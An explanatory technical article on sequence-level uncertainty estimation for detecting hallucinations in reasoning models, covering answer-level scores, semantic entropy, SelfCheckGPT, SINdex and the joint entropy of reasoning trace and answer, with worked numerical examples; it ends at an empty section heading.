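# Sequence-level uncertainty estimation for detecting hallucinations in reasoning models

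## What is a hallucination in a reasoning model, and what is uncertainty over a whole output?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and some of the fluent statements it produces are false, which researchers call hallucinations. Uncertainty estimation is one way to detect them. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs and treats a wide spread as a warning. Sequence-level methods measure this spread over everything the model writes, not just one word or the final answer. The difference matters most for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

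Q denotes the question, R the reasoning trace, and A the final answer. R includes all the intermediate text, even detours and abandoned attempts, and A is the response to the question that follows the trace. Many reasoning models enclose the trace in tags, so separating R from A usually takes no judgement.

### Three ways for an output to fail

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. It also cites an older distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) also includes output that the supplied context does not support. All of these fit the definition "fluent output that is false or unsupported", but that definition doesn't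 specify which part of the output has to be false.

Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 6, which is 102. It might make a mistake in its working and give the wrong answer, 112. It might write that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 44 but still give the total as 102, reaching the right answer through a false step. Or its trace might arrive at 102 while its final answer is 112, so the answer does not follow from the trace.

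Reasoning models often reach right answers after false steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini-2.5-Flash each of a set of short factual questions 100 times and checked the facts in every trace with a search-enabled verifier. On one question set, traces containing at least one false fact still ended in a correct answer 26.4% of the time, compared with 41.4% for traces with no false facts. On another, the figures were 32.2% and 71.1%. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, which would inflate these gaps, but a gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question.

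*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses "reasoning hallucination" to mean invalid or unsupported steps that look coherent, even when the final answer is plausible. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines solutions from a small Qwen3 model that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. It sorts them into six types, including a leap to the answer that human annotators could not connect to the preceding work. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models gave correct answers after corrupted traces even when the question had been removed, so solving the problem afresh cannot fully explain how they recover.

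A reasoning model's answer can contradict its trace. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) gives the minimal example of deriving x = 5 and then concluding x = 7. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, found real cases by having a simulated user challenge correct answers. After a single "Are you sure?", a trace from Qwen3-32B ended on the correct option, C, but the model answered D. On two multiple-choice sets, when an answer first flipped from right to wrong, the trace still ended on the correct option about half the time.

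Those rates come from adversarial dialogue, but mismatches also occur without pushback. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to compare traces with answers for small models that reason about images. The trace and answer did not match in 8% to 16% of outputs from a 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the benchmark, and in 100% of outputs from a 2-billion-parameter model on one puzzle set. The count includes traces with no conclusion to extract, so the highest figures may partly reflect empty reasoning. Answer format also seems to matter, since *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) reports more mismatches on tasks that require a brief, constrained answer than on open-ended ones.

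Even an answer that matches the trace may not depend on it, though. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that when the conclusion of a trace was edited, the answers of six open models often did not change with it, partly because the models kept reasoning after the trace had ended. Models also differ in where errors enter. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn written requirements into software diagrams. DeepSeek-R1 erred most often in going from its reasoning to the diagram code, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in going from the requirements to its reasoning (on only 20 traces).

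Most detection experiments ignore these distinctions when they label their data. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination as a property of the answer. Its detector takes the question, trace and answer as input, but the labels mark only whether the answer is true. If a detector flags a false step in a trace that ends in a correct answer, this labeling counts the flag as a false alarm.

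### The probability of an output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of these:

$$p(y \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

The trace comes first and the answer after it, so the product splits at the boundary:

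$$p(r, a \mid q) = p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid r, q)$$

Lowercase letters stand for a particular trace and answer. If a trace has probability 0.02 and the answer has probability 0.9 given that trace, the output has probability 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. This factorization is exact whether or not the answer uses the reasoning, so it also holds for an output that derives x = 5 and concludes x = 7.

The probability of an answer regardless of route is a different quantity, because it adds up the contributions of every possible trace:

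$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid r, q)$$

An answer can therefore be nearly certain given the trace that preceded it but unlikely overall, if most other traces lead to different answers.

### Entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the average surprise of a random outcome, where an outcome of probability $p$ has surprise $-\log_2 p$ bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_{x} p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

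A certain outcome has entropy zero, a fair coin has 1 bit, and four equally likely answers have 2 bits.

Suppose a model is asked for the year of an event and writes one of two traces with equal probability. After the first trace it always answers 1912. After the second it answers 1912 half the time and 1915 half the time. Overall, the answer is 1912 with probability 0.75 and 1915 with probability 0.25, so its entropy is $H(A) = 0.81$ bits.

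Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty left in one quantity once another is known. The answer has 0 bits of entropy given the first trace and 1 bit given the second. Each trace has probability 0.5, so $H(A \mid R) = 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ bits.

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer: $I(R;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid R) = 0.31$ bits. It is symmetric, so knowing the answer reduces uncertainty about the trace by the same amount. None of these numbers depends on which answer is true, so they would be the same if the event had happened in 1908.

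Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, gave the sequence-level formulation that later detectors draw on. Working on machine translation and speech recognition, they treated the entire output as one random outcome and took the entropy over all possible outputs. This entropy is infeasible to compute directly, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of just ten tokens, and a reasoning trace can run to thousands. In practice, one estimates it by averaging over a handful of sampled outputs. Malinin and Gales also divided by length to make short and long outputs comparable, but the result is then a rate per token and no longer the entropy of the output.

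### Uncertain about what?

The same output carries uncertainty at several levels. In Pesaranghader and Li's example for a single token, a model completes "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates" by assigning 0.6 to "raise", 0.3 to "cut" and 0.1 to "hold". The entropy is 1.30 bits, which they report as 0.90 because they use natural logarithms, as Malinin and Gales do. These three words give different forecasts. If they were "raise", "increase" and "lift" with the same probabilities, the token entropy would be the same, but the forecast would not be in doubt.

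Uncertainty about a claim is meant to reflect only whether a single statement is true, regardless of its wording, which is useful when a long response is mostly right. Uncertainty about the answer concerns the distribution of final answers across all the reasoning paths that lead to them. Semantic entropy, for instance, groups sampled answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Uncertainty about the whole sequence covers the wording, reasoning path and conclusion together.

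Scoring more of the output is not automatically better. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose et al., 2026) points out that the probability of a sequence is different from the reliability of its answer, because the probability depends on length and phrasing and because many sequences express the same conclusion. If every token has probability 0.99, an output of 100 tokens has probability 0.37, and one of 1,000 tokens has probability 0.00004. Incorrect answers also tend to be longer, as the paper notes, so a score that sums over tokens may detect errors largely through their length.

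The argument for including the trace is that answers can agree when the reasoning does not. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows four sampled outputs for one question. Three of the answers mention New York City, but the traces diverge and contain unsupported claims. This example motivates estimating the joint entropy, the uncertainty over trace and answer together. But diverging traces are weaker evidence of hallucination than diverging answers, because several sound lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

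### Why uncertainty might signal a hallucination

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it was known. The model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. A birthday can't be inferred from other facts, so a model that did not learn the date in training has little basis for giving one day a higher probability than another. If it spread its probability evenly over 365 days, the entropy would be 8.5 bits, and a few repeated samples would show that it was guessing. Kalai and colleagues also argue that common benchmarks reward guessing over "I don't know", which would explain why an answer sounds confident when the distribution behind it is wide.

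Using uncertainty as a detector assumes that a model concentrates its probability where it is right and spreads it where it is wrong, but either part of this assumption can fail. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered only 2 or 3. The correct answer is 1, so every answer was wrong, yet the entropy over two distinct answers is at most 1 bit. In the extreme case, described by Pesaranghader and Li, a model gives the same false output every time, and entropy stays low because the probability is concentrated on the error.

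A wide spread of probability over outputs may be harmless, since a task such as translation has many good answers. Malinin and Gales used an ensemble of separately trained models to distinguish this data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty, which comes from what a model has not learned. If every model spreads its probability in the same way, the task allows many outputs. If each model is confident but they disagree, they lack knowledge. The mutual information between the output and the choice of model measures this disagreement. Detectors for reasoning models usually have only one model, so the entropies they compute mix the two kinds of uncertainty.

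### What a detector can see

Black-box methods use only the text. They can sample several outputs and compare them, which works with any commercial model that returns its trace. Grey-box methods also need the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. White-box methods read the model's internal state. For example, Zhang and colleagues perturb that state at the point where the trace ends and check whether the answer changes.

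When a provider withholds a model's probabilities, a common workaround is to run the model's text through a second, open model and use that model's probabilities. Pesaranghader and Li caution that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from the first's wherever their knowledge or style differs.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors output a risk score, and the usual way to grade them is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Take six outputs, ranked by score:

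| Output | Risk score | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.7 | correct |
| 3 | 0.6 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.4 | wrong |
| 5 | 0.3 | correct |
| 6 | 0.1 | correct |

Pairing each of the three wrong outputs with each of the three correct ones gives nine pairs. Output 1 scores above all three correct outputs, and outputs 3 and 4 each score above two. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A tie counts as half a pair. Chance gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

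AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration, the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers, depends on their values. Read as probabilities of error, the six scores average 0.5, which matches the half of the outputs that are wrong. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 0.78 but implies an error rate of 25% when the true rate is 50%. A detector that assigned 0.5 to all six outputs would match the true error rate but would not help anyone choose which outputs to check.

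Expected calibration error, the standard summary of calibration, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. If a model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence and six are correct, the gap for that group is 0.3. Pesaranghader and Li recommend this measure for exposing confident hallucinations that entropy misses. However, it requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong. It can show that a model is overconfident overall, but not which of its new answers is false.

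## How is uncertainty estimated from the final answers alone?

The simplest detectors discard the reasoning trace and score only the final answer. Most of them predate reasoning models and were designed for short factual answers. The model first writes the main output to be judged, usually by taking the most probable token at each step. It then randomly samples $N$ more answers to the same question, $a_1, \dots, a_N$. Some scores use the token probabilities of these answers, and others only compare their text.

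### Token probabilities

The most direct score is the log-probability of the answer, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, write as a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(a \mid q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Suppose a model answers "New York City" in three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Their product is 0.684, so the answer has a surprise of 0.55 bits. Every extra token adds to the surprise, so long answers look riskier. The common correction is to divide by the number of tokens, which gives 0.18 bits per token here.

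But dividing by length means that confident filler lowers the uncertainty score. If the model writes "It is headquartered in New York City" and gives each of the four extra tokens a probability of 0.99, the average falls to 0.09 bits per token, although the model is just as uncertain about the city. Kuhn and colleagues say that length normalization has worked in practice but has little theoretical justification. They interpret it as assuming that expected uncertainty doesn't depend on length, which fails on tasks where longer answers are less certain.

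Using only the least probable token avoids the dilution. In the example, that token's surprise is 0.32 bits with or without the filler. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) tested both average and maximum token surprise on 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Ranking the sentences by GPT-3's own token probabilities gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 83.2, compared with 73.0 for a random ranking. This area measures how well a ranking puts inaccurate sentences first.

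A related score, token entropy, averages the surprise of every token the model could have written at a position, weighted by each token's probability. In the Bank of Canada example, the entropy is 1.30 bits whichever word the model writes, while the surprise is 0.74 bits for "raise" and 3.32 bits for "hold".

Averaging token entropies over an answer also loses information. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, removed the difference in mean entropy between hallucinated and correct outputs and found that the shape of the entropy distribution still distinguished the two. Their score combines the mean and the maximum, after converting each to its rank among token entropies from correct outputs. On ten models and eight question-answering benchmarks, it performed about as well as methods that need several samples.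 The tests used ordinary language models writing at most 256 tokens, so the result may not carry over to long traces.

All of these scores need only one output. Predictive entropy, the uncertainty over all possible answers, needs several, because one estimates it by averaging the surprise of the sampled answers. The length-normalized version divides each answer's surprise by its token count $T_i$:

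$$\mathrm{LNPE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T_i} \log p(a_i \mid q)$$

Kuhn and colleagues warn that improbable answers dominate such averages, which makes them noisy when few answers are sampled. The term "length-normalized predictive entropy" is also ambiguous, because Wang and colleagues use it for average token entropy. A token's entropy is the expected value of its negative log-probability, so the two measures agree on average at any one position, but they can differ a lot on a particular output.

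### Asking the model

P(true), which Kadavath and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the model as its own judge. The detector samples several answers, puts them in a new prompt with the answer to be judged, and asks whether that answer is true. The score is the probability the model gives to "true":

$$P(\text{true}) = p(\text{``true''} \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_N, a)$$

Results under this name are not always comparable because the prompts differ. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) puts worked examples before the question, each containing an answer, some samples and a mark for correctness. Wang and colleagues use no examples. The examples require labeled data, and the model can learn from them that an answer is usually wrong when the samples vary widely. With either prompt, a model that gives a wrong answer because it learned something false may also judge that answer correct.

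### Semantic entropy

Predictive entropy treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to remove this effect. Their example is a model asked for the capital of France, which answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over these strings is 1.36 bits. Merging the first two gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.47 bits, a better reflection of how little doubt there is. (Kuhn and colleagues report 0.94 and 0.33 because they use natural logarithms.)

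The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample $N$ answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other. A natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier that labels one text as entailing, contradicting or neutral towards another, checks both directions. The question goes in front of each answer, since "Paris" alone makes no claim.
3. Add up the probabilities in each cluster $c$ and take the entropy over clusters:

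$$SE(q) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid q) \log p(c \mid q), \qquad p(c \mid q) = \sum_{a \in c} p(a \mid q)$$

Kuhn and colleagues checked the second step by labeling 300 generations by hand. The classifier was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions from TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, which asks questions about a given passage. Two answers must entail each other to share a cluster. "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris", but "Paris" doesn't entail "Paris, on the Seine", so they are put in different clusters. Grewal and Bonilla (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, argue that this strictness makes semantic entropy overestimate uncertainty when answers differ in minor wording or in additional correct detail.

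The third step also has a problem. Nobody can list every possible answer, so Kuhn and colleagues estimate the entropy by averaging $-\log p(c \mid q)$ over the clusters found. As printed, their formula gives every cluster equal weight, however probable it is. For two clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 1.74 bits, but the entropy is 0.47 bits. Counting each cluster once for every sample in it would correct the weighting. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argues more broadly that semantic entropy was introduced without proper theoretical grounding, and derives estimators from the established theory for classifiers.

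Farquhar and colleagues published a journal version of the method in *Nature* in 2024. It targets what they call confabulations, arbitrary and possibly wrong answers that change with something as irrelevant as the random seed. Kossen and colleagues describe the usual design as ten samples per question, clustered greedily: each new answer joins an existing cluster if it and a member of that cluster entail each other, and otherwise starts a new one. The journal version also has a discrete variant, which needs no token probabilities and therefore works with black-box models. It sets the probability of a cluster to the fraction of samples in it, $n_c / N$:

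$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N} \log_2 \frac{n_c}{N}$$

Suppose ten samples split 6, 3 and 1 among three meanings. The fractions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which contribute 0.44, 0.52 and 0.33 bits, so the entropy is about 1.30 bits. It would be zero if all ten samples agreed and 3.32 bits if they all differed.

With few samples, this score is very coarse. Five answers can split in only seven ways:

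| Cluster sizes | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.72 |
| 3, 2 | 0.97 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 |

A dataset of thousands of questions scored this way therefore has many ties, and each tie between a wrong and a correct output counts as half a pair in the AUROC. The entropy estimated from five samples is also at most 2.32 bits, even for a model guessing evenly among 365 birthdays, whose true entropy is 8.5 bits. Small samples also miss rare answers, and an answer with probability 0.1 is absent from five samples 59% of the time.

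### Comparing answers directly

Semantic entropy is a score for the question, so it does not depend on which answer the main output gave. In the 6, 3, 1 example, the entropy is 1.30 bits whether the main output agrees with six of the samples or only one. This is a serious limitation if the aim is to judge a single output.

SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, scores the main output against the samples. They tried five ways to compare them: embedding-based sentence similarity, automatically generated quiz questions, a small word-frequency model built from the samples, an NLI model, and a prompt asking another language model whether a sample supports the sentence. The NLI version, which Wang and colleagues use as a baseline, averages the probability of contradiction between sentence $s$ of the main output and each sample $a_i$:

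$$S_{\mathrm{NLI}}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{z_c(s, a_i)}}{e^{z_e(s, a_i)} + e^{z_c(s, a_i)}}$$

$z_c$ and $z_e$ are the classifier's raw scores for contradiction and entailment. If the classifier makes no errors and different answers contradict each other, the main answer scores 0.4 when it agrees with the six samples, 0.7 when it agrees with the three, and 0.9 when it agrees with the single sample.

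The formula leaves out the neutral class, so a sample unrelated to the sentence can still get a high contradiction score. For example, if the raw scores are 5 for neutral, 1 for contradiction and −1 for entailment, the classifier gives contradiction a probability of only 0.02, but the formula gives 0.88. A vague or incomplete sample could therefore count as strong evidence against a correct answer.

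Embeddings allow a comparison without an NLI model. An embedding is a vector that represents a text's meaning, and texts with similar meanings should have vectors pointing in similar directions. Semantic Embedding Uncertainty, Grewal and Bonilla's method, takes the average similarity over all pairs of answers, as Wang and colleagues describe it. Subtracting this from one turns it into a risk score:

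$$SEU = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

If answers with the same meaning had similarity 1 and all others had 0, ten samples split 6, 3 and 1 would contain 18 matching pairs out of 45, giving a mean similarity of 0.4 and an uncertainty score of 0.6. Real similarities are continuous, which avoids most ties and keeps a little extra detail from counting as a new meaning. However, an embedding model may well place contradictory answers close together if they share almost all their words, such as "The event took place in 1912" and "The event took place in 1915".

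Another method treats the answers as a network whose links are weighted by similarity. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) describes the score $\sum_i \max(0, 1 - \lambda_i)$, which Lin and colleagues derived in 2023 from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the network's normalized Laplacian matrix. If the answers form completely separate groups and each answer counts as fully similar to itself, the sum equals the number of groups. In this ideal case, the score is 3 whether ten answers split 6, 3, 1 or 8, 1, 1, so it doesn't reflect how dominant the most common answer is. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli also found that the performance of existing scores varied widely across models and datasets, and they proposed combining several instead of choosing one.

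### SINdex

SINdex, short for Semantic Inconsistency Index, combines clusters with similarities. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *SINdex*, group answers by hierarchical clustering of their embeddings, and report AUROC gains of up to 9.3% over earlier methods. In the form that Wang and colleagues use, each cluster's share of the samples, $p_l$, is multiplied by the average similarity between its members:

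$$p'_l = p_l \cdot \frac{\sum_{x<y \in C_l} \cos(e_x, e_y)}{\binom{|C_l|}{2}}, \qquad \mathrm{SINdex} = -\sum_{l} p'_l \log p'_l$$

The score has the form of an entropy, but the adjusted weights $p'_l$ need not sum to one. Five answers in a single cluster with average similarity 0.92 have a total weight of 0.92 and a score of 0.11 bits, whereas plain cluster entropy would be zero. This helps break ties between sets of answers that each form a single cluster, because their scores can now differ.

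The adjustment doesn't always raise the score when answers are more dispersed. The function $-p \log p$ peaks at a weight of about 0.37, so shrinking a weight that is already below that point reduces its contribution. In the 6, 3, 1 example, suppose the average similarity is 0.95 in the cluster of six and 0.90 in the cluster of three. The large cluster's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.57, and its contribution rises from 0.44 to 0.46 bits. The middle cluster's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.27, but its contribution also falls, from 0.52 to 0.51 bits. Looser agreement within a minority answer can therefore slightly lower the estimated uncertainty.

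A cluster with one answer is a bigger problem. It contains no pairs, so the average similarity is zero divided by zero, and Wang and colleagues do not give a rule for this case. An implementation has to choose one:

- **Set the similarity to 1.** A lone answer keeps its full share. The 6, 3, 1 example scores 1.30 bits, and five completely different answers score 2.32, as in plain entropy.
- **Set the similarity to 0.** The lone answer disappears. The example scores 0.97 bits, and five completely different answers score zero, less than five answers that nearly agree.

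Setting it to 1 is the only sensible choice of the two, since the other gives the lowest possible risk score to the strongest sign of guessing. But code that sums similarities from zero and guards against division by zero could easily produce the other value. Clusters of one are common with five samples, so anyone reproducing a SINdex result should check this detail. Wang and colleagues set the clustering threshold at a similarity of 0.9 and found that SINdex performed markedly worse at 0.95, presumably because matching answers began to fall into separate clusters.

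### Answers without their traces

When a reasoning model produces the samples, each answer comes at the end of its own trace. The detector keeps only the answer, so the chance that a sample ends in answer $a$ is the probability of that answer regardless of route, $p(a \mid q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\, p(a \mid r, q)$. As the number of samples grows, the fraction that end in $a$ approaches this sum. Nobody has to list the traces or calculate their probabilities, because traces turn up in the sample as often as the model writes them. (Strictly, this is the distribution under the sampling settings. Wang and colleagues sample at temperature 1 but exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which removes some rare traces.)

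Self-consistency samples several full outputs, picks the most common final answer, and measures confidence by that answer's share of the samples. Researchers first used it to improve accuracy on reasoning tasks, but a low share is also a sign that the answer may be wrong. In the 6, 3, 1 example, the winning share is 0.6. Cluster entropy uses the same counts but also depends on how the remaining samples are spread, so a 6, 4 split has the same winning share but a lower entropy, 0.97 bits.

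The uncertainty left after one fixed trace, $H(A \mid R = r, Q)$, is a different quantity. Estimating it requires keeping that trace fixed and repeatedly sampling only the answer. In the earlier example of a model dating an event, this uncertainty was zero after the first trace and 1 bit after the second, compared with 0.81 bits for the answer overall. So a particular trace can increase uncertainty, even though traces reduce it on average.

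For a reasoning model, the entropy of the final answer after a fixed trace can be much lower than the entropy across samples that each have a new trace. Suppose that every trace ends by stating a conclusion and that the model always copies it into the final answer. The entropy after any fixed trace is then zero, even if ten samples with new traces split 6, 3 and 1 among three answers. Fixing the trace hides the uncertainty because it arose earlier, when the model chose a line of reasoning.

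This affects every answer-level score that uses token probabilities. A reasoning model's answer-token probabilities are conditional on the trace it has just written, so they give $p(a \mid r, q)$, not $p(a \mid q)$. Averaging the negative log-probability of many sampled answers, each after its own trace, estimates the conditional entropy $H(A \mid R, Q)$, which is zero in the copying example. Semantic entropy has the same flaw if it sums these conditional probabilities, but the discrete variant does not, because it counts answers. Conditioning on the trace may be one reason probability-based scores do poorly on reasoning models in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

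### Same answer, different routes

Counting answers includes the final answer from every trace but ignores the reasoning that led to it. Four samples can share an answer because they all followed the same argument or because four incompatible arguments happened to reach the same answer, and an answer-level score is identical in both cases.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a question from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts: "Robert Smith founded the multinational company headquartered in what city?" A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 produced a main output and three samples. Wang and colleagues show excerpts from all four:

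| Company the trace arrives at | Final answer |
|---|---|
| "Smith & Nance", after considering Procter & Gamble | New York City |
| A company now part of Ogilvy | New York City |
| Smith Barney, founded by a William A. Smith | New York City |
| "Smithson's Insurance" | Washington, D.C. |

They label the output a hallucination. The three traces that end in New York City name three different companies, and one of them replaces Robert Smith with another founder. At most one of these lines of reasoning could be right. Many companies have their headquarters in New York, so unrelated guesses could easily lead to the same answer.

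The example is not entirely clear-cut, because only three of the four answers agree. This gives an entropy of 0.81 bits, so cluster entropy would already indicate some uncertainty. If the fourth answer had also been a New York company, the entropy would have been zero and every sample would have supported the main answer, even though the model would have had no more information about which company Robert Smith founded.

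## What does the joint entropy of reasoning and answer measure?

A score that responds to the reasoning as well as the answer has to treat the whole output as one random outcome. The entropy of that outcome is the joint entropy, the average surprise over all pairs of trace and answer:

$$H(R,A \mid Q) = -\sum_{r,a} p(r,a \mid q) \log_2 p(r,a \mid q)$$

(Strictly, conditioning on $Q$ also means averaging over questions. A detector works on one question at a time, so each entropy below is for a single fixed question.)

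### The two decompositions

The probability of an output is $p(r \mid q)\,p(a \mid r, q)$. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the surprise of an output is the surprise of its trace plus the surprise of its answer given that trace. Averaging over all outputs gives

$$H(R,A \mid Q) = H(R \mid Q) + H(A \mid R,Q)$$

The first term is the model's uncertainty about which trace it will write. The second is the doubt about the answer that remains, on average, once the trace has ended. Since $I(R;A \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid R,Q)$, the same quantity also equals

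$$H(R,A \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) + H(R \mid Q) - I(R;A \mid Q)$$

$H(A \mid Q)$ measures how much the answers to a question vary, whichever reasoning trace leads to them. Adding it to the trace entropy double-counts the uncertainty that the trace and answer share, so the formula subtracts their mutual information.

Wang and colleagues propose the second form as the quantity hallucination detectors should estimate. They argue that detectors built for short answers estimate only $H(A \mid Q)$, while a reasoning model does much of its inference in the trace. The joint entropy also rises when traces diverge, even if the answers match, as in their New York City example. They interpret the three terms as the variability of the reasoning, the variability of the answers, and how strongly the reasoning supports the answers. This motivates their detector, RACE, but they do not prove that wrong answers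 have higher joint entropy.

Mutual information is also an imperfect measure of support. It measures whether different traces lead to different answers. If every trace soundly proves the same answer, the answer has zero entropy, so the mutual information is zero. But suppose half of a model's traces derive x = 5, the other half derive x = 6, and the model always answers with a number two higher than the one derived. The trace then determines the answer, so the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely answers, even though every answer contradicts its trace.

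### A worked example

Suppose a model can produce eight equally likely reasoning traces for a question. Four lead to answer X and two lead to Y. The other two reach no conclusion, and the model then answers X or Y with equal probability.

| Quantity | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Trace entropy, $H(R)$ | $\log_2 8$ | 3 |
| Answer entropy, $H(A)$ | X has probability 0.625, Y has 0.375 | 0.954 |
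| Answer entropy given the trace, $H(A \mid R)$ | 1 bit for a quarter of the traces, 0 for the rest | 0.25 |
| Mutual information, $I(R;A)$ | 0.954 − 0.25 | 0.704 |
| Joint entropy, $H(R,A)$ | 3 + 0.25, or 3 + 0.954 − 0.704 | 3.25 |

Calculating the joint entropy directly from the outputs gives the same result. Six outputs each have probability 1/8 and a surprise of 3 bits, and four each have probability 1/16 and a surprise of 4 bits, so the average surprise, weighted by probability, is 3.25 bits.

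Now suppose one of the undecided traces always leads to X and the other always leads to Y. The answers still split 0.625 to 0.375, but the joint entropy falls to 3 bits. The joint entropy would also be 3 bits if all eight traces led to X, so it does not distinguish complete agreement from a five-to-three split.

When the trace fixes the answer, $H(A \mid R,Q)$ is zero and the joint entropy equals the trace entropy. Any rise in answer entropy comes with an equal rise in the mutual information between trace and answer, which cancels it in the joint entropy. Real models come close to this case when their traces state a conclusion and the final answer repeats it. A detector that aims to catch disagreement among answers therefore has to measure answer entropy separately, because even an exact value of the joint entropy may not reveal that disagreement.

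### Wording and length

When traces are long, the answer contributes very little to the joint entropy. The trace entropy is the sum of the model's uncertainty at each token, averaged over traces. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) reports a mean entropy of 0.45 nats, or 0.65 bits, per token for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. At that rate, a trace of 2,000 tokens contributes about 1,300 bits, while a choice between two answers contributes at most 1 bit. Another 200 tokens of reasoning would add 130 bits. Ranking questions by joint entropy would therefore largely rank them by trace length.

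Averaging token entropy over the trace, as Braun and colleagues do, corrects for length but doesn't give the answer more weight. In a 2,000-token trace, one bit of uncertainty about the answer adds only 0.0005 bits per token to the average.

Much of the entropy in a trace also concerns how the model phrases its reasoning. Papamichalis and Ruane separated out a "scaffold" of 71 connectives, such as "wait" and "thus", plus formatting tokens. They call all other tokens content. If $s$ is the probability that the next token belongs to the scaffold, the token's entropy splits exactly into three parts:

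$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_{\text{scaffold}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

$H_b(s)$ is the entropy of the choice between scaffold and content, and the other two parts are the uncertainty within each group. Suppose a model writes "Wait" with probability 0.25, "So" with probability 0.25 and "12" with probability 0.5. The entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 bits, even though 12 is the only number with nonzero probability.

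On MATH-500, the choice between scaffold (connectives and formatting) and content supplied 19.4% of the entropy, and the choice of scaffold token supplied another 19.3%, for a total of about 39%. The remaining 61% includes choices between synonyms such as "compute" and "calculate", so only part of it reflects doubt about the mathematics. Papamichalis and Ruane also found that the model's choice of connective carried 1.16 bits of information about the first content token after it, so a detector that ignored connectives would lose some information about where the reasoning was heading.

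### Sound variety and stable errors

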